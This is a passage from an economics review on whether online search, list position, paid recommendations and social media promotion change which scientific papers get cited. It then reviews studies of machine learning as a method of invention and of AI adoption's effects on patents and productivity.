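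After the launch, the older papers gained citations, including more from outside their own broad field. Within their own field, the results were mixed. Drivas concludes that if scientists have been combining distant fields less over recent decades, online search platforms are not the cause. His finding fits the evidence from China, where inventors stayed closer to familiar technology after they lost access to Google.

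Because Google Scholar also included the papers from the 1980s, Drivas's comparison shows how much more the older papers gained, not the tool's total effect. Google Scholar's launch also coincided with the digitisation of old journals. Evans's data show many issues from the 1940s to the 1960s coming online in 2004 and 2005, and in McCabe and Snyder's study, JSTOR had its largest effects on articles of about that age. Some of the gain that Drivas finds may therefore have come from researchers being able to open the older papers rather than being able to find them.

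Scientists can cite distant fields more often without citing a wider range of work from them. For example, a hundred biologists might all cite the same famous statistics paper because it appears at the top of their search results.

### Citations and the rate of discovery

None of these studies measured discoveries. A citation shows only that an author listed a paper. The average economics article had 56% more references in 2005 than in 1985, according to McCabe and Snyder, so more papers could be cited without anyone learning more from them. An uncited paper may still have been useful, since, as Kozlowski and colleagues note, authors forget sources or drop them for lack of space.

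McCabe and Snyder work out one case in which citations reveal a benefit. Suppose ten readers value an article at 1, 2, and so on up to 10. If getting a copy takes effort equivalent to 8, only two readers get it and cite it, and their total gain after subtracting that effort is 3. If online access lowers the effort to 6, four readers cite it, and their total gain is 10. Citations double, but the benefit more than triples because the two keenest readers also save effort.

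They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the percentage gain to readers is at least as large as the percentage rise in citations. The 10% rise from JSTOR would then be a minimum estimate of what its readers gained from those articles. The result also means that citations can stay flat while readers save a great deal of time. But the proof assumes that all readers face the same costs and that an extra source is worth as much to someone who already has fifty as to someone who has none. It also leaves out the loss to a field when its readers crowd onto the same ideas, which is Evans's main concern.

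A fall in the number of distinct papers cited is even harder to interpret. Scientists lose nothing when they stop citing papers they used only because their library owned them, unless one of those papers held an idea like Mendel's. The loss could then be large, and nobody would notice it for decades.

The closest thing here to evidence on research output is Arthur Eger's study of Austria, Germany and Switzerland, as described by Open Access News. Larger online collections were associated with a sharp increase in requests for full articles and, about two years later, with more published papers. Institutions with growing budgets can both buy more journals and hire more scientists, so the extra reading may explain little of the increase in papers.

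## Do rankings and recommendations change which work gets used?

Two lists of new papers come close to testing whether visibility alone changes what scientists cite, because their order depended mostly on when the papers arrived. A company that sells article recommendations went further by choosing at random which articles to promote.

### The top of the list

Physicists post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, often before a journal publishes them. Every weekday arXiv sends out a list of the new papers in each field, with full abstracts. In the early 2000s an astrophysics list had about thirty papers, and only the first two fit on a screen. The order depended on how soon after the 4 p.m. deadline the authors submitted, and neither the archive nor the search engine kept that order after that day.

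Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, looked up the citations of papers from 2002 to 2004 several years later. Astrophysics papers that had come first on arXiv's daily list had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down. But many authors had timed their submissions to get the top spot. The ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many submissions as almost any other ten minutes of the day, and papers from that rush had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers whose authors had not hurried. Authors seem to hurry to submit their stronger papers, which may explain part of the 83% gap.

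To isolate the effect of position, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached the top without trying, because few authors had rushed that day or because arXiv had moved an earlier paper off the list. These are their gains in median downloads (in the first 10 to 25 days) and median citations over papers further down:

| Field | Downloads | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +53% | +44% |
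| High-energy physics, theory | +44% | +38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +46% | +71% |

One day at the top of a list therefore seems to have raised citations for years. But the accidental first places weren't completely random. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, noticed that Europeans whose papers came first by accident had usually submitted them late in the evening or at night. Among theory papers, European ones had a median of 12 citations in first place and 8 in the middle of the list, while North American ones had 12 and 11. People who work at night may write papers that others cite more, but that can't be the whole explanation, because North American phenomenology papers had medians of 14 and 8.

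Papers at the end of the two high-energy lists also did better than those in the middle, although more than 80% of web readers saw the lists in the normal order. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that some readers skim the middle and pay attention again near the end. They also checked whether geography explained the dip in the middle. Asian papers often appeared mid-list and had about 30% fewer citations overall, but excluding them did not change the median for the middle.

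Economists have a similar list, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday to announce its new working papers. Until September 2015 the NBER listed papers by number, and staff assigned the numbers as papers cleared administrative checks, so authors could not predict their place. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that the paper at the top got 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than other papers that week. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to come first, which makes this a better experiment than arXiv's list. But the citation figure has a standard error of 13 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from a few percent to about 50%.

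The first-listed paper's advantage in views was nearly as large among subscribers with university addresses, so it did not come mainly from casual readers. The advantage was larger when the list was longer. Below first place, citations did not fall steadily with position. Feenberg and colleagues think this fits skimming, in which busy people look at only one or two prominent items.

The NBER responded by shuffling the order separately for each recipient. Its president, Jim Poterba, told subscribers that about the same number of people would now see each paper first, in a message reprinted in Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. This stops some authors from getting more attention through a lucky position, but each reader still pays most attention to whichever paper happens to be on top. Some arXiv users wanted the same change to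 its listings. Others objected that authors push their best work to the top, so a shuffled list would hide useful information.

Position probably matters in search results too. Haque and Ginsparg cite an analysis of search logs in which the chance of a click falls with rank r as r^−1.63. The second result would get about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth about 2% as many. Some of that drop occurs because good ranking puts the best matches first, so it overstates the effect of position alone.

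### The TrendMD trial

The company TrendMD shows recommended articles at the bottom of papers on thousands of journal websites. Some links are free, and others are advertisements that publishers pay for by the click. In 2018, TrendMD's co-founder Paul Kudlow and others ran a randomised trial of the advertisements.

A trial randomly picked eight of the top twenty journals in each of eight subject areas, by Google Scholar's ranking, and took 50 recent articles from each journal, 3,200 in all. A random half of the articles got sponsored links for six months from May 2018, and the other half got none. The trial paid $0.10 a click for 96,000 clicks, an average of 60 per advertised article.

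A relevance score determines how often each sponsored link appears, and two of its three components depend on past clicks. Suppose a cardiologist is reading an article on irregular heartbeat. Keyword overlap favours articles that use the same terms, collaborative filtering favours articles that other readers of this one went on to open, and her own browsing history favours subjects she has looked at before. Some promoted articles therefore appeared much more often than others. But the lottery decided which articles could be advertised at all, so the trial tests paid promotion to well-chosen readers, which is a little different from a recommender choosing freely among all articles.

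Kudlow, Bissky Dziadyk and colleagues reported the 12-month results in *The citation advantage of promoted articles in a cross-publisher distribution platform* (2020). Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach reported the 36-month results in *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (2021).

| Mean citations per article | Promoted | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
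| At the start | 1.04 | 0.86 | +21% |
| 6 months | 6.18 | 5.12 | +21% |
| 12 months | 15.16 | 10.10 | +50% |
| 36 months | 48.05 | 37.53 | +28% |

At 36 months, the promoted articles had on average 10.52 more citations than the others (95% confidence interval 3.79 to 17.25). After the first year, their lead shrank as a percentage but doubled in number of citations. Between months 12 and 36, the promoted articles collected 32.9 citations each and the others 27.4, a rate about 20% higher long after the links had disappeared. Popularity feedback would produce this pattern, but so would a promoted group that happened to contain better articles.

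The top row of the table makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The publishing consultant Phil Davis, reviewing the 12-month results in The Scholarly Kitchen, noted that the promoted articles had more citations before the trial began and came from journals with slightly higher impact factors. The gap in citations was widest in health and medicine, at 3.1 to 1.9. Kudlow replied that none of the differences was statistically significant and that random assignment can only produce differences by chance. That is true, but a chance difference can still distort a result if it predicts the outcome, and early citations were the strongest predictor of later ones in the trial's own analysis.

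Health and medicine also accounts for about 45% of the overall difference at 36 months. The gain in the other seven areas averages about 22%.

Davis also objected to using means, because a few heavily cited articles can pull a mean up. At 12 months, the median was 6 citations for promoted articles and 5 for control articles, a gain of 20%. Kudlow answered that the whole distribution had shifted, with a 75th percentile of 18 citations for promoted articles and 13 for control articles. Both points are consistent with a real gain closer to 20% than 50%.

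At 12 months the gain was statistically significant in only three of the eight subject areas, with the largest gains in health, medicine and the life sciences. At 36 months it was significant in none. These results are weak evidence about whether promotion works in a particular area, such as physics, because each area had only 200 articles in each group, and Kudlow and colleagues estimate that a reliable test would have needed 1,000 to 3,000. At 36 months promoted articles had a higher mean in every area except the humanities, and TrendMD's network includes few humanities journals.

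Four of the five people who ran the 12-month study were founders or employees of TrendMD, and the fifth had been Kudlow's academic adviser. All three of the follow-up's authors had ties to the company. One of them, Gunther Eysenbach, also founded the publisher of the journal in which it appeared, and that publisher earns a commission on TrendMD's services. The journal did not require the researchers to register the trial in advance, but they calculated the sample size beforehand and took the citation counts from an outside database, Scopus, which limits how much they could have influenced the result. Davis thought the trial's design was strong and accepted that the promotion had some positive effect.

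He was less impressed by the trial's comparison, which showed that a group with links did better than a group without but left open whether TrendMD's score is better than a simple list of articles with matching keywords. Kudlow and colleagues also report that the articles with the most clicks gained the most citations. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because the score favours articles that people already like to open, and those would probably have collected more citations anyway.

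Sixty clicks alone may not explain a gain of ten citations. Haque and Ginsparg cite an estimate from astronomy of about twenty reads per citation, which would make 60 clicks worth three. Promotion may also bring in readers indirectly. In an earlier trial with 400 articles, *Online distribution channel increases article usage on Mendeley*, Kudlow, Cockerill and colleagues (2017) found that promoted articles had 77% more saves in Mendeley, a reference manager, than control articles after four weeks. For every 10.8 page views through TrendMD, the promoted articles also had 6.8 more views from other sources than the control articles did. At that rate, 60 clicks would mean about 98 reads and five citations. That matches the gain at 12 months but is only half the gain at 36 months, so the rest would have to come from feedback or from the promoted group's head start.

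### Why tweets seem to do less

Trials of social media promotion mostly find little or no gain in citations. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers, each tweeted ten randomly chosen papers from a journal in their field. The study compared each tweeted paper with four untweeted papers from the same journal and month. In the five journals with download data, the tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet. Three years later, they had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither gain was statistically significant.

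In *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) followed 177 neurosurgery articles for 4.5 years after a single post about a random half of them. The table lists both trials alongside three earlier ones that Branch and colleagues describe.

| Articles in the trial | Promotion | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|
| 130, public health | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | +13%, not significant |
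| 694, cardiology | Tweet and a day of free access | +12%, disputed |
| 48, headache research | Large campaign across many media | +11% to +19%, depending on the database |
| 550, life sciences | One tweet by a well-known scientist | +7% to +12%, not significant |
| 177, neurosurgery | One tweet by the journal | −23%, not significant |

The cardiology trial first reported a 43% gain in citations and later reported a gain of 12%. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022), the trial would have needed 6,693 articles, about ten times as many as it had, to reliably detect a difference of one citation. Small trials tend to exaggerate any effect they find. A trial in heart and chest surgery reported a much larger gain, with citations up by 3.1 for tweeted articles and 0.7 for the rest, but an outside reanalysis found no benefit. In *The impact of Twitter/X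 promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial with 162 articles, the median article had one citation after a year in both the promoted and unpromoted groups.

Most of these trials were also too small to rule out a modest gain. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 330 to 770 tweeted papers, instead of 110, to confirm the gains they saw. The neurosurgery trial is more decisive about tweets, since its 95% confidence interval rules out a gain above 5%. But the promoted articles had no more website visits than the others, so the trial only tested tweets that brought in almost no readers.

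The number of extra readers may explain much of the difference between TrendMD and Twitter. In Branch and colleagues' trial, each tweet led to 18 clicks on average. At twenty reads per citation, that should add about 0.9 citations, and the observed gains were 0.6 and 1.4. TrendMD also reaches people who are already reading a related paper, while a popular scientist's followers include many members of the public, who don't write papers. Free access can also add readers without adding citations. In a randomised trial that Haque and Ginsparg cite, free articles had more downloads than paywalled ones but were no more likely to have been cited after a year.

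Branch and colleagues conclude that attempts to game attention don't work well in the scientific literature and that good papers get cited because they are good. Schmidt and colleagues lean toward the same view. The arXiv and NBER results count against a strong version of it, because a favorable position on a list raised citations among papers of similar quality.

Studies that follow people over time find larger effects. In a study by Julian Nyarko and David Pozen, joining Twitter raised law professors' citations by an average of 22% relative to a comparison group (abstract in The Faculty Lounge, *Law Professors Benefit From Social Media*, 2025). Professors choose when to join, so selection bias may explain part of the gain. In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X* (2025), Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz found that effects accumulated over time and were larger in computer science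 than in physics, and they suggest that word of mouth matters more in computer science.

### Do recommendations concentrate attention?

A recommender that learns from its users gives more exposure to items that people have already used, whereas a list ordered by time of arrival gives every paper a similar chance in the long run. Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar modelled this effect for online shops in 2009. In their model, customers choose partly by taste and partly by following recommendations, which depend on what others have bought. Sales can then concentrate on fewer products, because the system has no basis for suggesting something that few people have bought, even if many would like it. Each customer may still buy a wider range than before.

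Those two results fit together more easily than it seems. Suppose 100 scientists work in ten specialties, and each reads the one main paper in her own. Ten papers have ten readers each. A recommender then sends everyone the same popular paper on statistics:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers read per scientist | 1 | 2 |
| Share of all reading that goes to the top paper | 10% | 50% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.10 | 0.275 |

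Every scientist reads more widely and no paper has lost a reader, yet half of all reading now goes to one paper.

Hosanagar and Dokyun Lee later tested collaborative filtering in a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Recommendations reduced the diversity of total sales. Niche products sold more than they did without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so the niche products' market share shrank. Sales matter more than market share to a firm deciding whether to develop a niche product, so recommendations might make developing one more worthwhile. However, the experiment covered only products already on sale and did not measure how much a newly invented one would earn.

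The TrendMD trial provides some indirect evidence on concentration in science. Before the trial, citations were spread slightly more evenly in the promoted group than in the control group. At 12 months, the standard deviation of citations was 2.7 times the mean in the promoted group and 1.9 times the mean in the control group. At 36 months, the figures were 2.4 and 2.1. The promoted group may have become less even because the score gave the most exposure to articles that were already attracting clicks, or because the lottery happened to put a few very successful articles in that group.

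Haque and Ginsparg wrote in 2009 that shops and news sites earn more by steering people to what is popular, but warned that a scholarly site that focuses attention on fewer articles could harm both authors and readers. They preferred lists based on each reader's interests, so that a whole field would no longer see the same paper first.

### Moving citations and making discoveries

When one paper gains a citation, another may lose one. Suppose articles in two equal-sized groups would average 40 citations each without promotion, and promoting one group shifts five citations per article to it from the control group. The promoted articles would then average 45 citations and the control articles 35. The trial would show a 29% gain, although the total number of citations had not changed.

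In the TrendMD trial, most papers that lost citations to the promoted articles would have been outside the study, because its 1,600 control articles are a tiny part of the literature. The 28% gain is therefore probably a fair estimate for the promoted articles, but the trial can't show whether other papers lost as many citations as these gained or whether authors cited more papers overall. The promotion cost $9,600 for roughly 16,800 extra citations, or about 57 cents each. That is a good price for a publisher, but much too low for each extra citation to represent a discovery.

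Economists looking for jobs are a clearer case of the same problem. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (2026), Qiu, Chen, Cohn and Roth tweeted about the research of 519 candidates and had established economists share a random half of the tweets, according to the abstract on Market Design, a co-author's blog. The University of Michigan's School of Information reports that views of the shared papers rose by 400%. If universities were going to hire about the same number of economists anyway, the promoted candidates' gains in the job market came largely at the expense of the rest.

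Redirecting attention helps if it leads the reader to something better. A biologist who follows a link to a method she had not heard of may save a year of work. But Haque and Ginsparg suggest that many papers are nearly interchangeable in subject and quality, and that early luck determines which one becomes the standard reference. A reader who cites one of those instead of another loses nothing and gains at most a few minutes, but that citation counts the same as the biologist's.

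All these trials randomised papers or their authors, so they can show which ones gained attention but not whether readers did better research. Testing that would require giving recommendations to some scientists but not others, then comparing the research each group produces.

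## What did Cockburn, Henderson and Stern find about machine learning and innovation?

The recommendation trials tested tools that rank finished papers. Similar software can rank things nobody has tried yet, such as new drug molecules, and some economists expect that use to matter more for innovation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) argue that deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, may change how researchers in many fields make discoveries. Their evidence, first published in a 2018 working paper, shows machine learning spreading from computer science into other fields. They did not measure whether those fields then innovated faster, but other economists have since tried to.

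### Two kinds of far-reaching invention

A general purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in those sectors. The electric motor changed factories, farms, shops and house building. Better motors made new machines worthwhile, and demand for those machines paid for further improvements to motors. Cockburn and colleagues warn that companies may invest too little in this cycle. A company that designs an electric loom adds to the demand for better motors, which helps every other user of motors, but the company earns nothing from that benefit to others.

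The invention of a method of invention is a research tool that changes how people make inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches used the phrase in 1957 for hybrid corn. Breeders had mostly worked on better ways to self-fertilise corn. Double-cross hybridisation, which crosses two hybrids, gave them a way to breed a new variety for each region that also worked on other crops, so it was worth far more than any single variety.

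Lenses were valuable in both ways. Spectacles helped people directly, and microscopes and telescopes let scientists study things nobody had been able to see.

A research tool can change one field completely and be useless in others. The OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists genetically engineered for research, transformed biomedical work but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues sort technologies into four groups:

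| | Narrow use | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed-rule software, such as programs for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot can build a car without changing how engineers design one. Software that follows fixed rules can change research in one field, but someone has to write new rules for the next. A neural network adjusts its weights until its outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples, so researchers can apply the same method wherever they have enough examples. This is why Cockburn and colleagues put deep learning in the bottom right corner, though they present the placement as a possibility that needs testing.

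### From ranking documents to ranking molecules

Cockburn and colleagues describe much of research and development as a search in which each extra attempt takes a lot of skilled labour. Suppose a laboratory test costs $100 per compound, and a company can instead spend $400,000 on a model that predicts the result for $1 per compound. Screening 1,000 compounds is cheaper in the laboratory. Screening a million costs $100 million there and $1.4 million with the model, plus the cost of testing the most promising ones. A company that can screen a million compounds may also take on problems it would have considered hopeless before.

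Cockburn and colleagues again use the example of Atomwise, the drug-prediction company, which trained its neural networks on large amounts of data and reported much better predictions than conventional software gave. No drug found this way had reached the market when they wrote, and they use Atomwise to show how research might change, not as evidence that it had.

A search engine solves a similar problem when it predicts which documents a reader will find useful. A chemist can test a predicted molecule in the laboratory, but a search engine often has to rely on citations or clicks, so feedback from popularity is a greater danger with documents than with molecules. Molecular data are also biased, because chemists have results only for the compounds they chose to test.

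Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto, suggested in a comment published with the chapter that machine learning may be as useful for imitation as for invention, because it finds out what has worked and exploits it. His example is a news aggregator that uses machine learning to match readers with stories. Readers get a valuable new service, but some news sites have called it copyright infringement.

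Cockburn and colleagues also doubt that prediction can replace understanding. They imagine a deep learning system that quickly discovers the double helix from X-ray images of DNA. Someone would still have to notice that this structure suggests how living things pass on their traits, which takes a wider knowledge of biology.

### The papers and patents

To see whether deep learning was becoming a general purpose technology, Cockburn and colleagues collected AI papers from the Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, and AI patents from the US patent office. They used keywords, and for some patents the office's own classification, to sort the papers and patents into three branches of AI: learning, which includes neural networks; robotics, which covers machines that respond to their surroundings; and symbolic systems, which apply logical rules to symbols.

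| | Publications, 1990–2015 | US patents, 1990–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 58,853 (61%) | 3,832 (28%) |
| Robotics | 20,655 (22%) | 5,524 (41%) |
| Symbolic systems | 11,938 (12%) | 3,930 (29%) |
| Total, including general AI | 95,840 | 13,615 |

After 2009, learning papers appeared much more often outside computer science. Their number more than doubled in seven years, to just under half of all AI papers, while the number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated. Cockburn and colleagues estimate that nearly two-thirds of AI papers were in other fields by the end of 2015. Researchers outside the United States led the shift, and Americans then began to catch up.

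These are the numbers of learning papers in each field over two three-year periods:

| Field | 2004–2006 | 2013–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 271 | 970 | +258% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | +133% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | +123% |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | +105% |
| Radiology | 94 | 186 | +98% |
| Energy | 172 | 272 | +58% |
| Chemistry | 325 | 490 | +51% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | +45% |
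| Telecommunications | 291 | 404 | +39% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | +18% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | +13% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% |

### How much the counts can show

The number of scientific articles published each year also grew. It almost tripled between 1990 and 2013 in the Google team's data, which at a steady rate means growth of about 50% over nine years. Learning papers did little more than keep pace with that growth in chemistry and economics, and they fell behind it in physics and mathematics. They clearly outpaced it in the life sciences, medicine, radiology and materials science.

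Neurology is the most doubtful of these fields, because "neural network" can also mean a network of cells in a brain. The keyword list for learning also includes "reinforcement learning" and "decision-making," which psychologists use for people and animals. Some of the 970 neurology papers may have had nothing to do with AI. Neurology accounts for about a third of the increase outside computer science. Without it, the rise across the other ten fields is 57%, compared with 75% for all eleven.

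The robotics figures also make Cockburn and colleagues' contrast less clear. Outside computer science and telecommunications, robotics papers rose from 353 to 861, or 144%, while learning papers rose by 79% from a much larger base. But the robotics keywords include "computer vision," a field that deep learning was transforming at the time. Some of the growth in robotics papers may therefore be growth in deep learning.

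The patents offer less support than the papers. Robotics kept its lead, and growth in learning patents sped up only in the last few years of the data. About 77% of the AI patents were for computing, 2% for medicine and less than 1% for chemicals. Patent examination takes years, so applications from the boom in learning research might not have appeared in the data yet.

More importantly, none of these numbers measures the rate of innovation. A radiologist who publishes a paper on neural networks has adopted a new method, but may not find tumours any sooner. The 516 medical papers could be extra discoveries, or could replace papers the same people would have written using older statistics. Cockburn and colleagues say their results support at least one of their hypotheses, that learning has some hallmarks of a general purpose technology. They did not test whether it is a method of invention,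 and thought it was probably too early to look for knowledge passing between AI and the fields that use it.

The data also end in September 2015, before chatbots and AI search assistants arrived. Cockburn and colleagues multiplied that year's count by 4/3 to estimate the full year.

### Who holds the data

In 2019, the basic methods of deep learning were public, but much of the data was not. Cockburn and colleagues were concerned that a company with an early lead would collect more data, make better predictions and attract more customers, who would provide still more data. They name search engines, self-driving cars and cytology (the study of cells) as areas where companies might race to get ahead in this way. The companies would duplicate much of each other's spending, and the winner might be very hard to challenge.

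Society could also lose when data is divided among companies. Suppose that eight companies each hold a million medical images, and that each doubling of the number of images cuts a model's errors by 10%. Pooling all eight collections would double the data three times and cut errors by 27%. If each company keeps its images private, all eight models make more errors than a model trained on the pooled images would, and the patients of all eight companies are worse off.

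Cockburn and colleagues therefore recommend policies that encourage companies and researchers to share data. They also expect deep learning to make some fields easier to enter, since a newcomer could rent computing power instead of hiring specialists, as long as the data were free. Entry still looked easy when they wrote, with more than twenty companies working seriously on self-driving cars and none holding a decisive lead. The Herfindahl index for patents in different uses of AI ranges from 78 to 367 on a scale of 10,000, so even the most concentrated use has the equivalent of about 27 owners of equal size.

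Cockburn, Henderson and Stern also worried that if companies replace skilled technical staff with AI, fewer students may spend years training for those jobs, and some fields could run short of people able to make breakthroughs.

### Does machine learning count as general purpose?

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, used a longer list of search terms and found 260,459 documents on neural networks from 1990 to 2018. Research on neural networks grew in every broad area of science, but in 2018 it still accounted for only 2.6% of papers in technology, 1% in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences. They therefore preferred to call AI an "emerging" method of invention rather than a general purpose one.

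According to Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Goldfarb and colleagues compared job adverts for 21 technologies. Machine learning had the features of a general purpose technology in the deep learning era, but not before.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, ask the same question about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They see "suggestive evidence" that it is a general purpose technology and a method of invention. Scientists are among its heaviest users, and from 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI on their conference calls in connection with research. AI-related patents rose to about 50% above their earlier level, but most of that rise came in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. As in the 2019 chapter, these are mostly measures of use.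 Baily and colleagues leave open whether AI saves researchers writing time after they check and edit the drafts.

They also warn that the benefits can take decades to arrive. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists attribute to information technology came roughly fifty years later.

### Are papers that use neural networks better?

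Bianchini and colleagues compared health papers that used neural networks with other health papers from the same 100 journals. Their main analysis covers 356,037 papers and adjusts for factors such as field, year, number of authors and number of references.

They used a version of Wang and colleagues' novelty score, which is based on new pairs of journals in a paper's reference list. They ignored pairs that did not appear again within three years and gave higher scores to pairs from distant subjects. When they counted every journal, neural network papers were no more novel than others. When they counted only health journals, so that citing a computer science paper could not raise the score, neural network papers scored 18.6% lower than others.

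Papers that used neural networks received about 10% more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that researchers used the method mainly to go deeper into their own fields, which could be productive even if it narrows the range of ideas they combine. The comparison does not establish that neural networks caused either difference, because scientists with a conventional question and plenty of data may be more likely to use them, and a fashionable method may attract citations whatever its results.

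Bianchini and colleagues also checked the ambiguous keyword by leaving out neuroscience, which removed almost half of the neural network papers but did not change the conclusions. That makes their results more convincing, but it also shows how much neuroscience such a search can pick up, which matters for the neurology figures in the 2019 chapter.

### Computing power as a research input

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern predicted in their 2019 chapter that research will use more equipment and less labour. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this with 151 deep learning models from 2012 to 2021 that either classified images or found objects in them. For each model, they recorded its improvement over earlier models and the computing power it used, and they estimated the research team's skill from its publication history.

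In the combined data, 1% more computing was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skilled research effort with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. If companies divide their spending in proportion to these effects, computing should take about 34% to 37% of the research budget. Across all the estimates, that share ranges from 29% to 44%. Equipment and software accounted for only about 6% of spending on academic research in science and engineering in the United States in 2020.

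The shift matters for growth because companies can add computers much faster than the population can add scientists. More ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more computing, and the computing produces more ideas. In the long run, the growth rate of ideas is

n · (c + h) / (1 − c − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the workforce, c and h are the effects of computing and human effort on research, and φ, as in the growth model above, measures how much existing ideas help to produce new ones. Take n as 1%, h as 0.4 and φ as 0.5. If c is 0.1, growth is 1.25% a year. If c rises to 0.21, so that equipment takes 34% of the research budget, growth is 2.1%. Better search tools would work through φ instead. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 while c stays at 0.1 gives growth of 1.4%.

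Besiroglu and colleagues project productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year if deep learning spreads throughout American research and makes all of it as dependent on computing as computer vision is. Growth averaged 1.2% a year from 1948 to 2021. The projection is 1.6% to 1.8% using only their image classification data and 3.1% to 3.9% using only their object detection data, so it depends heavily on the task. It also depends on φ. If φ is 0.4 in the example above, growth with the higher c is 1.6% instead of 2.1%.

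Computer vision may not be typical of research. The field has huge sets of labelled images and standard tests of progress, while a biologist may have a few hundred samples and no agreed way to score results. Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to collect more data where a problem is valuable enough, but their calculation only shows what would happen if other fields came to resemble computer vision.

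### Companies that installed AI

If AI is a method of invention, companies that adopt it should invent more. Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli found that Spanish manufacturers that used AI also spent more on their own research and on equipment containing new technology. Higher spending fits the idea that AI makes research more worthwhile, but spending is an input to invention rather than a measure of it, and companies with growing research budgets may also buy AI.

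Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, studied output by tracking 2,600 listed American companies and the 791,040 patents they filed from 2011 to 2021. They used software installation records to identify when each company first installed an AI product, such as Google's machine learning tools. About a fifth did so during the period, starting in 2016. They compared each year's adopters with companies that had not yet adopted AI.

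Three years after adoption, adopters were filing about 19% more patents than the comparison group's experience would predict. Their patents also received more citations, after adjusting for year and technology. Exploitative patents, which mostly build on a company's existing knowledge, rose by 17%, and explorative ones by 21%. But in the year-by-year estimates, only the rise in exploitative patents was statistically significant.

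The originality score, which is higher when a patent cites a wider range of technologies, rose by 22%. The rise may have little to do with the patents themselves, because Acharya, Shao and Xu gave a score of zero to any year in which a company filed no patents. A company that goes from no patents to one ordinary patent therefore appears to become more original.

The results could reflect selection bias, since a company with a new, more ambitious head of research may adopt AI and would have filed more patents anyway. A simple version of this explanation is unlikely because adopters and non-adopters were on similar paths before adoption, and adopters had been spending less on research on average. Acharya, Shao and Xu also used companies' hiring links in 2010 with universities that were strong in AI, which made later adoption more likely, and the results held. However, graduates of those universities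 may have improved research in ways unrelated to AI, although the economists adjusted for links with top universities in general.

The records also do not show what a company used its AI for. A retailer that uses machine learning to forecast sales and a drug company that uses it to screen molecules both count as adopters. The finding that inventors at adopting companies became more productive fits the claim that machine learning is a method of invention, but it would be stronger evidence if the gains were largest where research teams used the software.

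In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) attribute half of the 2% average yearly growth in labour productivity across the American economy from 2017 to 2024 to software products and research on software. Their framework assumes that AI is a method of invention, so the result shows how large the contribution could be if that assumption is correct. Software also includes a great deal that is not AI.

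Acharya, Shao and Xu estimate that adopting AI raised a company's productivity by about 9% relative to companies without it. Part of that gap comes from a fall in productivity at the non-adopters, perhaps because they lost business to the adopters. After allowing for this fall, the researchers estimate the gain to the whole economy at about 0.61% in a typical year after adoption. That is more than nine times the yearly figure they cite from Acemoglu, whose estimate leaves out changes to research.

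## Do AI research tools raise output, and do they narrow the range of topics?

American companies that installed AI went on to file more patents, but patent counts don't measure much of what happens to a field when many of its scientists adopt the same tool. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied that question using 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They found that scientists who use AI publish far more than others and lead projects sooner, but papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. James Evans, a member of the team, argued in 2008 that online journals had narrowed what scientists cite.

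### Finding the AI papers

The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to see how AI affects other sciences.

To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained the language model BERT in two rounds. In the first, they used papers from eight AI journals and conferences as examples of AI papers, and a random 1% of the remaining papers as the other examples. They then ran the model on the whole database, picked out the journals and conferences where it classed more than 80% of papers as AI, and trained it again on papers from those. One version of the model used titles and another used abstracts, and the researchers averaged the two results to classify each paper.

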